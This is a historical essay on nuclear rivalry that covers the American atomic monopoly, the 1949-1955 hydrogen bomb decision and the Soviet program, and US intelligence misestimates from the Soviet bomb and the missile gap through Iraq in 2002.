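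In June 1948, although the United States was the world's only nuclear power, the Soviet Union closed the roads and railways to the western half of Berlin, which American, British and French troops occupied. The United States sent B-29s to Britain, the type of bomber that had attacked Hiroshima, though these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. Britain and the United States supplied the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

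People can read this crisis either way. The monopoly did not stop Stalin from starting it, and the airlift, rather than the bomb, defeated the blockade. But fear of the bomb may be one reason Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport planes. Stalin had other reasons to avoid a war, since his country was exhausted and he thought the next great war was decades away.

Stalin's show of firmness also harmed both sides. It alarmed the Western governments, which founded NATO in April 1949. Holloway concludes that American hopes of using the bomb as a political instrument, and Soviet fears of it, helped to break up the wartime alliance. To that extent, the American lead made the Soviet Union harder to bargain with.

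### Do nuclear threats work?

One crisis can't settle whether a nuclear lead brings leverage, so political scientists have studied many. *Standoffs* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2017) uses a list of 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001, in which a state demanded some change and threatened force if it did not get it (deterrent threats, by contrast, warn a state against doing something). A compellent threat counts as successful if the target met every demand and the threatening state did not have to use force.

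Threats by states with nuclear weapons succeeded 20% of the time, and threats by states without them 32%. When only the threatening state had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16%, against 33% in all other cases. Once the statistics allow for the balance of conventional forces, the stakes and other factors, the predicted chance of success is 29% for nuclear states and 41% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The safest reading is that nuclear weapons did not make threats more effective, rather than that they made them less effective.

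Sechser and Fuhrmann explain this by arguing that nuclear threats are poorly suited to most demands. A state that wants a city or territory can't get it by destroying it. The outcry after a nuclear attack would also hurt the attacker more than winning most disputes would help it, and the other side knows this. Eastern Europe during the American monopoly fits this explanation well, since the United States could not have used an atomic bomb to liberate Warsaw.

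A possible flaw is that nuclear states may make demands that are harder to win. Sechser and Fuhrmann found the reverse, at least by their measure. They treat demands over territory or leadership as high stakes, and these made up 51% of the nuclear states' demands, compared with 72% of other states' demands.

They did not measure how much a state asked for, and a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva shows why this matters. Suppose a strong state demands 90% of whatever is in dispute, a weak one demands 30%, and each gets what it demands half the time. Their success rates are the same, but the strong state gets 45% on average and the weak one gets 15%. A nuclear lead could therefore bring bargaining power without raising the success rate.

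Other researchers get different results from different data. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal found that a state with a nuclear monopoly over its opponent was more likely to prevail in a crisis. Matthew Kroenig compared crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons and found that the side with more of them tended to win. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85% of the cases in the crisis data these studies use contain no coercive threat. The data also count victories in war as successes, including the 1991 Gulf War, even though Iraq had rejected the American ultimatum.

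Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, think both camps have mostly counted threats made by states that own nuclear weapons, rather than threats to use those weapons. They find only ten real compellent nuclear threats since 1945 and judge that three succeeded. One was Truman's warning to Japan after Hiroshima. They leave out Berlin in 1948 because the American aim there was deterrence.

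All of this evidence about the monopoly is indirect. Sechser and Fuhrmann's list of failed threats by nuclear states has no American entry before 1964, and Downes and Glaser include no case between 1945 and 1956. Between Nagasaki and the first Soviet test, the United States seems to have made almost no threats of the kind these scholars study.

### Why nobody attacked while there was time

If a rival is sure to build the weapon and talks have failed, only force can stop it, as several people concluded. Groves wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would let only firm allies make atomic weapons and would destroy any other country's capacity to make them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the following years that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. The mathematician John von Neumann favored an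 early attack.

These proposals take the argument's premises more seriously than most of its supporters did. Anyone who believed that a Soviet bomb was certain and intolerable had only a few years to act, and would never again have such an advantage.

The practical objections to an attack were severe. The United States had few bombs and did not know where to drop them. Gordin says that the West had no human spies in the Soviet Union during these years. American planners did not know when the Soviet project had begun or where its reactors were. The Soviet army could have responded to an attack by occupying Western Europe, so a war meant to protect the West might have led to the loss of Paris and Rome.

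Many Americans also thought such an attack would be wrong. In April 1950, after the monopoly had ended, NSC-68, a review of American strategy, considered and rejected preventive war. It predicted that the Soviet Union would fight on and could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. This reluctance also limited the value of the lead, because Stalin could see that the United States was sending its soldiers home and did not expect it to attack.

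### What four years of monopoly bought

From August 1945 the commitment premise was true. Stalin wanted a bomb more than almost anything else, and no offer that Washington was willing to make would have changed that. Whether he would have built one if the Americans had not is a separate question. He had left the work to a small laboratory for nearly three years, which suggests that he was in no hurry.

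The timing premise was false for the Soviet Union. When the German threat disappeared in late 1944, the Soviet Union was the nearest remaining rival, and it had perhaps a thousand people working on a bomb and hardly any uranium. If the Americans had stopped then, the Soviets would have needed well over four years to build one and would have had much less reason to hurry. The fear of losing a close race to Moscow therefore could not have justified carrying on, though stopping may still have been wrong because the war with Japan continued.

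Nobody can test the premise that the rival's version would be worse here, because Stalin never had a monopoly. He blockaded Berlin without a bomb, and it is hard to believe he would have been gentler with one. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, justified his own work on the opposite ground, that the world is safer with more than one nuclear power.

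The American nuclear monopoly was useful against Japan. It may also have made Western Europe feel safe enough to rebuild. It would have mattered a great deal if Stalin had planned to invade, but there is no sign that he did. The monopoly brought no Soviet concession in Eastern Europe and no agreement on the bomb.

American leaders could not have known most of what is now in the Soviet archives, and their forecasts of when the monopoly would end ranged from two years to never. But they knew they had very few bombs, and Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, and Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, had warned them that secrecy would lead to an arms race. American leaders could have decided before August 1945 what they wanted from the Soviet Union while the lead lasted and what they would give in return, but Baruch did not present an offer until ten months into the monopoly.

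## The decision to build the hydrogen bomb, 1949–1955

In 1945 most American atomic scientists guessed that the Soviet Union would need four or five years to build a bomb. The first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, explains in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the test surprised Washington because many officials had forgotten the estimate or never heard it, and thought of the Soviet Union as technically backward. York also wrote a book on the episode, *The Advisors* (1976).

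Most of the responses officials proposed would expand existing efforts, such as producing uranium and atomic bombs. The exception was a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. Its leading advocate was Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos. Physicists had worked on the theory at low priority for seven years without practical results.

### The advisers' answer

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear program, asked its General Advisory Committee whether the United States should develop the hydrogen bomb. Eight of the committee's nine scientists, including its chairman, Robert Oppenheimer, met in Washington on October 29 and 30, 1949, and none endorsed developing it.

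The committee thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. The weapon's power alarmed the members. Once a fission bomb can ignite a supply of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, designers can make the explosion bigger by adding more deuterium, which is cheap. The only limit is how much the vehicle delivering the bomb can carry, and a ship could carry far more than an aircraft. The committee had in mind a weapon that would release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing bombs and devastate 20 to 100 times the area.

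Oppenheimer, Harvard's president James Conant and four others signed a majority annex urging the United States never to build a hydrogen bomb, which they feared might become a weapon of genocide. They argued that an American program would not deter the Soviet Union from building one, and that if the Soviet Union ever used it, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They therefore accepted that the rival might build the weapon anyway, but denied that this would put the United States at much of a disadvantage.

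The committee's figures support the point about retaliation. The area a bomb devastates grows more slowly than its energy, so a bomb 1,000 times as powerful as the existing ones would devastate only as much area as about 100 of them, and the United States already had more than 100.

The other two members present, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, used even stronger language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they suggested that the United States invite every other nation to join it in pledging not to develop the bomb. They argued that the pledge needed no inspectors because other countries would very probably detect a test.

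Their proposal relied on a technical fact the whole committee had noted, that nobody could be sure a design worked without exploding it. This limited the value of research as insurance, since calculations alone could not prove a design. But it made a pledge easier to check, because a country would have to test its bomb in the open.

The eight recommended producing more bomb material and more atomic weapons for use on the battlefield, so none of them was proposing general restraint. They also supported "boosting", which uses a little fusion fuel to make a fission bomb more efficient, and this would have kept some fusion research going.

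### The case for a crash program

Teller's allies included the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence, Senator Brien McMahon, and Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners. In York's summary, they argued that the Soviet Union was bound to build a hydrogen bomb sooner or later, so forgoing it would make the United States a second-class power at best and amount to surrender at worst. They saw no moral difference between this weapon and any other. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, also considered a Soviet monopoly intolerable.

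This case combines the commitment premise with the worse-version premise, but has little to do with timing. Even if the Soviets were certain to succeed eventually, the United States still had to ask how much time it had, and whether it could start later and finish soon enough.

The two sides also had different concerns. The advisers asked whether the United States could retaliate, while the advocates feared that a Soviet Union with the bigger bomb could coerce other countries. The American atomic monopoly had won almost no concessions from Stalin, so that experience gave little support to the advocates' fear.

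On January 31, 1950, President Truman sided with the advocates and directed the commission to "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb (quoted in Goncharov, 1997, *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union*). Four days earlier, Klaus Fuchs had confessed to spying at Los Alamos, where he had attended a secret conference on the Super in 1946. Hirsch and Mathews (1990) write in *The H-Bomb* that the Fuchs case definitely influenced Truman's second directive, issued six weeks later, which ordered an all-out program.

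Truman never asked the Soviet Union whether it would also refrain from building the hydrogen bomb. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, neither government ever raised the possibility of an alternative with the other, and they may have missed a great opportunity for arms control.

### A weapon without a working design

The design that Truman's advisers had argued about, Teller's Super, did not work. A fission bomb was supposed to heat one end of a long cylinder of liquid deuterium, and fusion would then spread along it like a flame. Starting the fusion required tritium, a form of hydrogen heavier than deuterium. A reactor that produced one kilogram of tritium could instead have produced about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs.

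Within months of Truman's decision, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his assistant Cornelius Everett calculated that the Super would need far more tritium than Teller had assumed. Ulam and Fermi then found that the fusion reaction would probably die out anyway. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war, wrote a secret history of the program in 1952, which Hirsch and Mathews got partly declassified. In it he concluded that every important point of the 1946 plan had been wrong. He said in an interview that Ulam could have done the calculations before Truman's decision, since the data were already available.

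The design that worked came in early 1951. Ulam proposed using a fission bomb to compress a separate package of fusion fuel, and Teller suggested doing it with the bomb's radiation instead of its shock wave. They set out this "two-stage" design in a joint report on March 9. The crash program deserves some credit for the design, because Teller was building on preparations for one of the program's tests.

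The main events in the two countries are listed below. A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is the energy of a million tons. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki released about 20 kilotons.

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| June 1948 | Low-priority studies continue | Government orders work on a hydrogen bomb |
| January–February 1950 | Truman's directive (January 31) | Government sets dates for building and testing one (February 26) |
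| March 1951 | Teller–Ulam design | |
| November 1952 | "Mike", two-stage, 10 megatons; "King", a pure fission bomb, 500 kilotons | |
| August 1953 | | "Layer cake", one-stage, 400 kilotons |
| March–April 1954 | "Bravo", two-stage, 15 megatons | Designers discover the two-stage principle |
| November 1955 | | Two-stage bomb, 1.6 megatons |

Each side could claim to be ahead for a while. Mike weighed some 80 tons with its cooling equipment and was not a usable weapon, whereas an aircraft could carry the Soviet layer cake. The two-stage bomb of 1955 was more powerful than its yield suggests, because its designers had halved the explosion for safety.

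### Would the Soviet Union have held back?

Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb began well before Truman's decision. In *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, German Goncharov, a physicist at the Russian weapons laboratory with access to its archives, describes a first study in 1945 and a small theoretical group from June 1946. In March 1948 Fuchs gave a Soviet agent in London a detailed description of the Super, and a translation reached Stalin within six weeks. The Soviet leaders took it as a sign that the Americans might be making major advances, and in June they ordered official work on a hydrogen bomb.

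The Americans were making no such advances. They were studying the hydrogen bomb at low priority, much as a country would if it wanted research only as insurance. News of this research leaked and helped start the Soviet program.

The order of June 1948 also brought in a team that included Andrei Sakharov, a young physicist. That autumn he thought of the layer cake, a design that surrounds an atomic bomb with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel. Teller had thought of something similar in 1946 but found it less interesting because its power could not grow without limit. So when Oppenheimer's committee met, the Soviet Union had an official program and a design that would work. The committee wrote that it was by no means certain the Soviets would produce a Super within a decade, but they did so about six years after the meeting.

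Truman's announcement still seems to have made a difference. Soviet scientists had recommended further steps in June 1949, but Lavrentii Beria made no new administrative decisions on them until the day of the announcement. A government committee discussed the hydrogen bomb within four days, and on February 26 the government ordered a one-megaton "layer cake" bomb to be ready by 1954, according to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates*. The timing suggests that the announcement prompted the order but doesn't prove it. Beria had been busy with the first atomic bomb until August 1949, and the laboratory was already recruiting for the hydrogen bomb that December.

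Sakharov had no doubt that Stalin and Beria would have gone ahead with the hydrogen bomb even if the United States had held back. He wrote in his memoirs that they would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness. He was too junior in 1949 to know what Stalin was thinking, but his view fits Stalin's conduct during the talks on the Baruch Plan.

Soviet designers could also have settled for a fission bomb. In July 1950 the laboratory's council learned that an improved one could reach several hundred kilotons, about as much as the first layer cake. Goncharov writes that the council refused to let it replace the hydrogen bomb, partly because fusion promised virtually unlimited energy, the feature that had horrified the American committee. But the designers knew by then that the Americans were going ahead, so their decision is weaker evidence of what they would have done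 if the Americans had held back.

### Did American tests give the secret away?

Radioactive dust from a bomb test drifts around the world, and experts can learn something about the bomb from it. Vannevar Bush and Oppenheimer had both warned that the Mike test would give the Soviets useful information. Hirsch and Mathews argue that they were right. The heavy elements in Mike's dust had absorbed enormous numbers of neutrons, and a good physicist might infer from this that something had strongly compressed the fuel. Bethe agreed, and thought that working from the dust would take about three years, the time between Mike and the Soviet two-stage test. He also said that British scientists had told him they got the idea from the dust of the 1955 Soviet test, which the Americans had shared with them.

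Carson Mark, who took over Bethe's job at Los Alamos in 1947, did not believe the Soviets could have worked out Mike's construction from its debris, according to Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed*. *The radioactive signature of the hydrogen bomb* (1991) also disputes the claim that signs of so many neutrons would lead a competent scientist to the design.

A once-secret Soviet document makes the fallout theory look unlikely. In *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands*, Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues (1955) report that Soviet scientists caught only tiny amounts of dust from Mike, and only in March 1953, about four months after the explosion. They made their first systematic study during the American tests of spring 1954. Aircraft with filters flew 390,000 kilometers over the Soviet Union and China, and the clouds were about a hundred times less radioactive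 than expected. The scientists could tell that the American bombs used fusion, but judged them similar to their own layer cake. They signed the report in February 1955, when their colleagues had known the two-stage principle for nearly a year.

Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, add that even after Soviet scientists had developed their own two-stage design, they were unsure whether the American bombs worked the same way. The scientists would have known if they had worked out the American design from test fallout or obtained it through espionage.

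The spies had delivered part of it. In 1946, Fuchs and John von Neumann had proposed igniting the Super with a small package of fuel compressed by radiation. Fuchs passed this on in 1948, as a former Soviet intelligence chief confirmed at a conference described in *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (De Geer, 2018). Bethe was therefore wrong to think that Fuchs knew nothing of value. But the Soviet designers thought using a shock wave would be simpler, and they kept Fuchs's version as a backup without analyzing it. De Geer points out that both countries had the main ingredients for years, while Teller was attached to the Super and Sakharov to the layer cake.

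The American tests did give the Soviets confidence that a better design existed. A month after Mike, Beria ordered his scientists to make every effort to finish the layer cake. By early 1954 they had given up on their own copy of the Super and were considering a two-stage bomb, but doubted that they could make it work. Goncharov writes that Bravo finally made it clear to them that an effective technique existed and that the Americans had found it. They concluded by elimination that it had to be some kind of two-stage bomb, and they worked out the use of radiation in March and April. Goncharov has good reason to stress the independence of Soviet science, which makes this admission more believable.

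### How long could the United States have waited?

York tried to calculate the risk of following the committee's advice. In his counterfactual, the United States drops the Super in 1950 but works harder on fission bombs and boosting. The Soviet Union ignores this restraint and tests its "layer cake" bomb in August 1953, as it really did.

By then the United States would have had King, the 500-kiloton fission bomb that Bethe had first proposed as a substitute for the Super. So the Soviet test would only have brought the two sides level in the power of a single bomb. The Americans would have detected the test at once and begun a crash program of their own. They would have had better computers than in 1950, as well as results from the boosting experiments. York estimates that they would have tested a multimegaton bomb between September 1955 and April 1956.

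He then considers two possibilities for the Soviet side:

- In his "worst plausible" world, the Soviet Union still tests its two-stage bomb in November 1955, at most five months before the Americans.
- In his "most probable" world, it has no Mike to spur it on or learn from, and doesn't test such a bomb until 1957 or 1958, after the Americans.

York thinks that even in the worst case, a Soviet lead of a few months would not have mattered. A country typically needs several years to go from a first test to a large number of weapons, and the United States had more production capacity. In the meantime, the United States would still have had its atomic bombs.

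The rule for the latest safe start gives a similar answer. The United States took 33 months to get from Truman's directive to the Mike test (*B*), and the Soviet Union tested its two-stage bomb 70 months after the directive (*R*). The Americans could therefore have waited 37 months, until the end of February 1953, and still tied. York assumes they start in August 1953, more than five months later, so they may come second in his worst case. If American tests sped up the Soviet program, *R* would have been longer without those tests, and the Americans could have waited even longer.

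One objection is that a second attempt might have taken much longer than 33 months. In his history, Bethe thought the two-stage design "came about by a series of accidents", and that Ulam and Fermi's results would have led nearly any other scientist to give up on the hydrogen bomb. A separate Soviet team reached the design three years later, which makes it look less accidental. But that team knew from the Bravo test that there was something to find, and the Americans in York's scenario would not have known this until the Soviet two-stage test.

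Later evidence about the layer cake raises a more serious problem for York, who thought a bomb of that type had no real effect on the balance. Wellerstein and Geist found that the Soviets were developing a larger version with a predicted yield of 1.8 megatons. This version was ready for testing by August 1955, and the Soviets set it aside only because the two-stage bomb was better. In the scenario York thought most probable, the Soviets would have had no two-stage bomb, so they would probably have tested the larger layer cake in 1955.

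That would have frightened Washington, but it would hardly have been a disaster. By the committee's ratio of energy to area, a 1.8-megaton bomb devastates a little over twice the area that King would. It also needed about four times as much nuclear explosive as the two-stage bomb, which made it so expensive that the Soviet Union could not easily have built many.

York also saw a possible gain in waiting. If the two-stage design had arrived a few years later, Eisenhower and Khrushchev would have been in power, and both were more interested in limiting arms than Truman and Stalin had been. York put the chance that they would have stopped the weapon at much less than even, but he thought the benefit would have been great enough to justify a small risk.

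### What Truman could have known

The commitment premise largely held. The Soviet Union had an official program 19 months before Truman's decision, and nothing in the archives suggests that an American promise would have stopped it. The evidence is weaker for the multimegaton bomb than for the layer cake, because Soviet designers found the two-stage principle only after the American Mike and Bravo tests had shown them that a better design was possible. American work therefore sped up the Soviet program, though much less than Hiroshima had.

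The claim that delay would be disastrous was much weaker. Advocates argued as if Soviet hydrogen bombs would appear in large numbers without warning. Truman's advisers could not observe the Soviet program directly, but they knew that American aircraft had detected radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic test and that a hydrogen bomb would need testing too. The United States also had a growing stock of atomic bombs. It could have continued the theoretical work, finished Ulam's calculations, and waited to decide on a crash program until it had a design or the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen bomb.

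The United States had another chance to seek an agreement before the Mike test. In 1952 Bush urged the secretary of state to postpone the test and first ask the Soviet Union to agree that neither country would test hydrogen bombs. The agreement would have needed no inspectors, because each side would have detected a violation at once. Stalin might well have refused or cheated, but the United States would then have had a finished device ready to test. It exploded Mike on schedule, three days before the presidential election.

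## Mistaken estimates of rival weapons programs

In 1950 Truman had to decide about the hydrogen bomb without knowing how far the Soviet Union had got. Anyone who uses the argument faces the same difficulty, because the commitment and timing premises are forecasts about a rival. Governments usually get such forecasts from intelligence agencies. The Allied fear of a German bomb rested on a forecast that proved wrong, and American agencies made four more famous mistakes between 1948 and 2002, underestimating the rival once and overestimating it three times.

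### A Soviet bomb in 1953

In July 1948 the CIA told Truman that the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953, and that the earliest "remotely possible" date was mid-1950 (memorandum reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*). The Soviets tested a bomb on August 29, 1949, less than 14 months later. According to War on the Rocks' *Industrial Hubris*, General Groves had predicted that it would take them 20 years, and Truman thought they would never manage it.

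The forecast of the first Soviet bomb became less accurate as U.S. intelligence analysts did more work on it. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) recounts that in October 1946 they expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 they doubted that the Soviets could have one before 1953. On August 24, 1949, five days before the Soviet test, they again gave mid-1953 as the likely date.

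Analysts started from the supply of uranium. Prewar geological surveys showed little good ore in the Soviet Union, and Britain and the United States had bought up most of the supply elsewhere. Then, in early 1947, an informant at a chemical works in the Soviet zone of Germany reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made only three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for that much pure calcium was making uranium metal, and each month's shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of the metal.

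In a June 1947 report, the analysts wrote that the calcium seemed to point to two large plutonium reactors. But reactors of that size would have needed more ore than they thought the Soviet Union had, so they concluded that it was probably running no more than a small pilot reactor. They used their ore estimate to dismiss the best evidence that the estimate was wrong. Something similar happened in mid-1949. A document at the National Security Archive mentions a finished Soviet plant that looked as if it was for extracting plutonium. The analysts suggested that they might have misread the evidence, or that the Soviets had built the plant before they had anything to extract.

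They also took their timetable from the American project and, Steury notes, did not believe that Soviet spies had gained anything useful from it.

Jackson, in *Book Review Roundtable*, summarizes a different explanation by Vince Houghton, the historian of the Alsos mission: intelligence on Germany succeeded because Groves controlled all of it, and intelligence on the Soviet Union failed because nobody did. This may explain part of the failure, but the calcium reports did reach the right analysts, who gave more weight to the geology.

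### Seven hundred bombers

The next mistake was an overestimate. In the summer of 1955, the Soviet Union displayed its new long-range jet bomber, the Bison, at an air show. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* explains that the same ten aircraft apparently flew past the reviewing stand in different formations, so observers counted at least 20. Since an air force never has all its aircraft ready to fly, the observers inferred a fleet of up to 40.

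In 1954 American agencies expected the Soviet Union to have about 100 heavy jet bombers by mid-1959. In March 1956 they raised the forecast to 400 Bison jets, plus 300 Bears, which were large propeller-driven bombers. They soon lowered their forecasts. In *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, John Eisenhower compared the later estimates for his father, the president. The 1957 estimate for 1959 was 250 to 450 heavy bombers and tankers, and the 1958 estimate was 100 to 150. In the end the Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service.

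In the 1956 estimate, the agencies wrote that the Soviet Union "could acquire" such a force and probably would, but that they could not say so with confidence. They lacked good evidence of Soviet plans, so they asked how many bombers Soviet leaders would need to attack American nuclear forces and assumed they would build that many. The agencies also listed the possibility that the Soviet Union would put its effort into missiles instead, which it did.

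Howard Stoertz, who joined the CIA's estimating staff in 1956, recalled in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that the expected Soviet bombers were not appearing in air force units and did not seem to be leaving the factories. In July 1956 the new U-2 spy plane photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bison bombers at any of them. The White House could then refuse the Air Force's requests for extra B-52 bombers, according to *Metz, France*, a museum's history page. But the government would not reveal how it knew, so the dispute in Congress continued.

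### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a weapon that could reach the United States and that no existing defense could stop. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American politicians and journalists soon warned of a "missile gap", predicting that the Soviet Union would have many more ICBMs than the United States in the early 1960s.

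The forecasts below are all for roughly the same date. They come from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) and *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and from two documents published by the State Department, including the September 1961 estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*.

| When the agencies made the forecast | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch in mid-1961 |
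|---|---|
| December 1957 | As many as 500, perhaps a year earlier |
| February 1960 | 140–200 |
| Later in 1960 | CIA 150, Air Force 200, Army and Navy 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (the Air Force dissented, with about 50) |

Even the last figure was too high. According to a 1963 estimate, also from the State Department, the Soviet Union had deployed its first type of ICBM at only one complex, with four launchers. The United States was ahead by 1961 and probably by 1959.

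American analysts knew a lot about the Soviet missile because they could track nearly every successful test flight. The tests showed that the rocket was powerful and reliable, but gave little sign that it was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers. Soviet leaders seem to have decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller model, but American analysts didn't work this out until three years later.

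In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who headed the CIA's Board of National Estimates, wrote in a draft briefing note that the evidence on missile numbers was so poor that the analysts would have preferred not to give any figures. They gave them anyway because the missile was the one threat the United States could not counter, and military planners needed figures to work with.

It was also much harder to show that the missiles did not exist than to show that they did, because one photograph could prove a launch site existed, but proving that there were hardly any required photographs of almost the whole Soviet Union. The U-2 could not cover that much ground, and President Eisenhower, worried about Soviet protests, stopped the flights for 16 months. Day explains in *Of myths and missiles* that Air Force analysts could always argue that the missiles were in the areas nobody had photographed.

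In April 1960 a small group from several agencies, led by an Army major, correctly reported that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational ICBM site in the Soviet Union. This contradicted the official estimate, and the agencies responded by setting up a permanent group to study the question further.

Satellite photography settled the matter. In August 1960 the first successful American spy satellite brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights had. By September 1961 the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be.

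### Iraq in 2002

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, including probably 100 to 500 tons of chemical agents. Most of them also believed that Saddam Hussein had restarted the nuclear program. They expected Iraq to have a nuclear weapon between 2007 and 2009, or within a year if it could buy the fissile material abroad. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear program.

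The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had no militarily significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons. Most US intelligence agencies had thought Iraq's aluminum tubes were for enriching uranium, but the tubes were for artillery rockets. Much of the case that Iraq had biological weapons rested on a report of mobile germ laboratories that an Iraqi defector in Germany had made up.

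A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that U.S. intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It found that analysts had in effect demanded proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. Analysts who estimated the missile gap had similarly decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployed Soviet missiles did not mean there were none.

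Unlike the Soviet Union in 1960, Iraq let inspectors in. UN teams returned in November 2002. By early March 2003 they had found no stockpiles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had reported no sign of a revived nuclear program. Waiting a few more months would have given policymakers better evidence than the October 2002 estimate.

### Budgets, bluffs and overcorrection

The agencies that overestimated a threat often stood to gain from doing so. Bird and Bird note in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the highest missile forecasts came from the Air Force, which would have operated most of the American missiles built in response. Its forecast for mid-1963 was 700 Soviet ICBMs, compared with the CIA's 400 and the Army and Navy's 200. The low forecasts may also have suited the Army and Navy, which were competing with the Air Force for money. Even an honest analyst has to fill gaps in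 thin evidence with assumptions, and people who have spent their careers preparing for a threat are likely to assume a large one.

But budgets explain why the forecasts differed better than they explain why all of them were too high. The CIA had no missiles to pay for, yet its estimate for mid-1961 was much closer to the Air Force's than to the Army and Navy's. Even the Army and Navy's estimate of 50 was several times too high. All the forecasters expected the Soviet Union to build roughly as many missiles as it could and as they thought its strategy required.

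The rival can also mislead on purpose. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs. That June a CIA paper treated this as fact. Nearly two years later, in the spring of 1961, a well-placed Soviet officer, Colonel Oleg Penkovskiy, told the CIA that the boasts were a bluff. Saddam Hussein denied having weapons of mass destruction but obstructed inspectors for years, partly because he wanted Iran to fear that he still had some.

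These bluffs weaken a common argument for the commitment premise. People often quote a rival's leaders to show that it is determined, but a weak rival has good reason to sound strong. In 1944 Oppenheimer worried about the reverse, that Germany was pretending to be behind. A rival's public statements are therefore poor evidence unless someone can check them independently.

An underestimate can also contribute to a later overestimate. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than American agencies had believed. The 2005 commission reported that analysts were determined not to repeat that mistake, which was one reason they interpreted later evidence so pessimistically. The surprise of 1949 is a weaker explanation for the bomber and missile gaps, because the air display and Sputnik would have alarmed analysts anyway.

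### The force built after the gap had closed

Before Sputnik, Eisenhower thought that 20 to 40 long-range missiles would be enough. By September 1967, the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos, 656 Polaris missiles on 41 submarines, and about 600 long-range bombers. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara gave these figures in his speech *Mutual Deterrence* (McNamara, 1967).

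The missile gap cannot be the whole reason for this buildup, because the Kennedy administration knew by September 1961 that the gap did not exist. That month the services were still arguing over how many Minutemen to buy in the 1963 budget. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended 100 in fixed silos. The Army and Navy agreed, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs wanted 300, and the Air Force wanted 600. The commander of the American bomber force hoped for 10,000 in all. One Pentagon adviser later said the final total of 1,000 was simply a round number.

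A weapons program can outlast the false alarm that started it. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap, Congress wanted a large force, and the factories were already at work. In December 1963, budget director Gordon proposed postponing the last 50 missiles and slowing production of others (*Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*). He listed the objections he expected, including that estimates of American strength relative to the Soviet Union were uncertain, although by then the uncertainty was about how large the American lead was.

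The Soviet Union was at first too far behind to match this force, but it had some 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles. In 1962 Khrushchev tried to put such missiles in Cuba, within reach of the United States. After that failed, the Soviet ICBM force grew from an estimated 205–235 launchers in mid-1964 to 1,527 in October 1972. The 1972 figure comes from an intelligence paper posted on The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents.

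This time the Americans underestimated the Soviet force. In March 1963 the intelligence agencies saw no sign that the Soviet Union was trying to match the American force in numbers, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63, March 22* (1963). That may have been true then, but in late 1965 they still expected only 500 to 800 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1970. A year later, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* gave a new forecast of 800 to 1,100 by mid-1971, and the actual force outgrew both forecasts. Not all the analysts had become complacent. Many still thought the Soviet Union wanted to be superior in every kind of strategic weapon, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, though the Board of National Estimates doubted that the Soviets could hope for decisive superiority.

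McNamara said in the 1967 speech that the Soviet buildup was partly a reaction to the American one, and that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known what the Soviet Union was planning. The timing supports him but doesn't prove him right. The Soviet Union was working on its second generation of ICBMs before Kennedy took office and would certainly have deployed some. The American buildup better explains why it went on to build more than 1,500 than why it built any. To that extent, the mistaken American belief about Soviet missiles helped lead the Soviet Union to build more of them.

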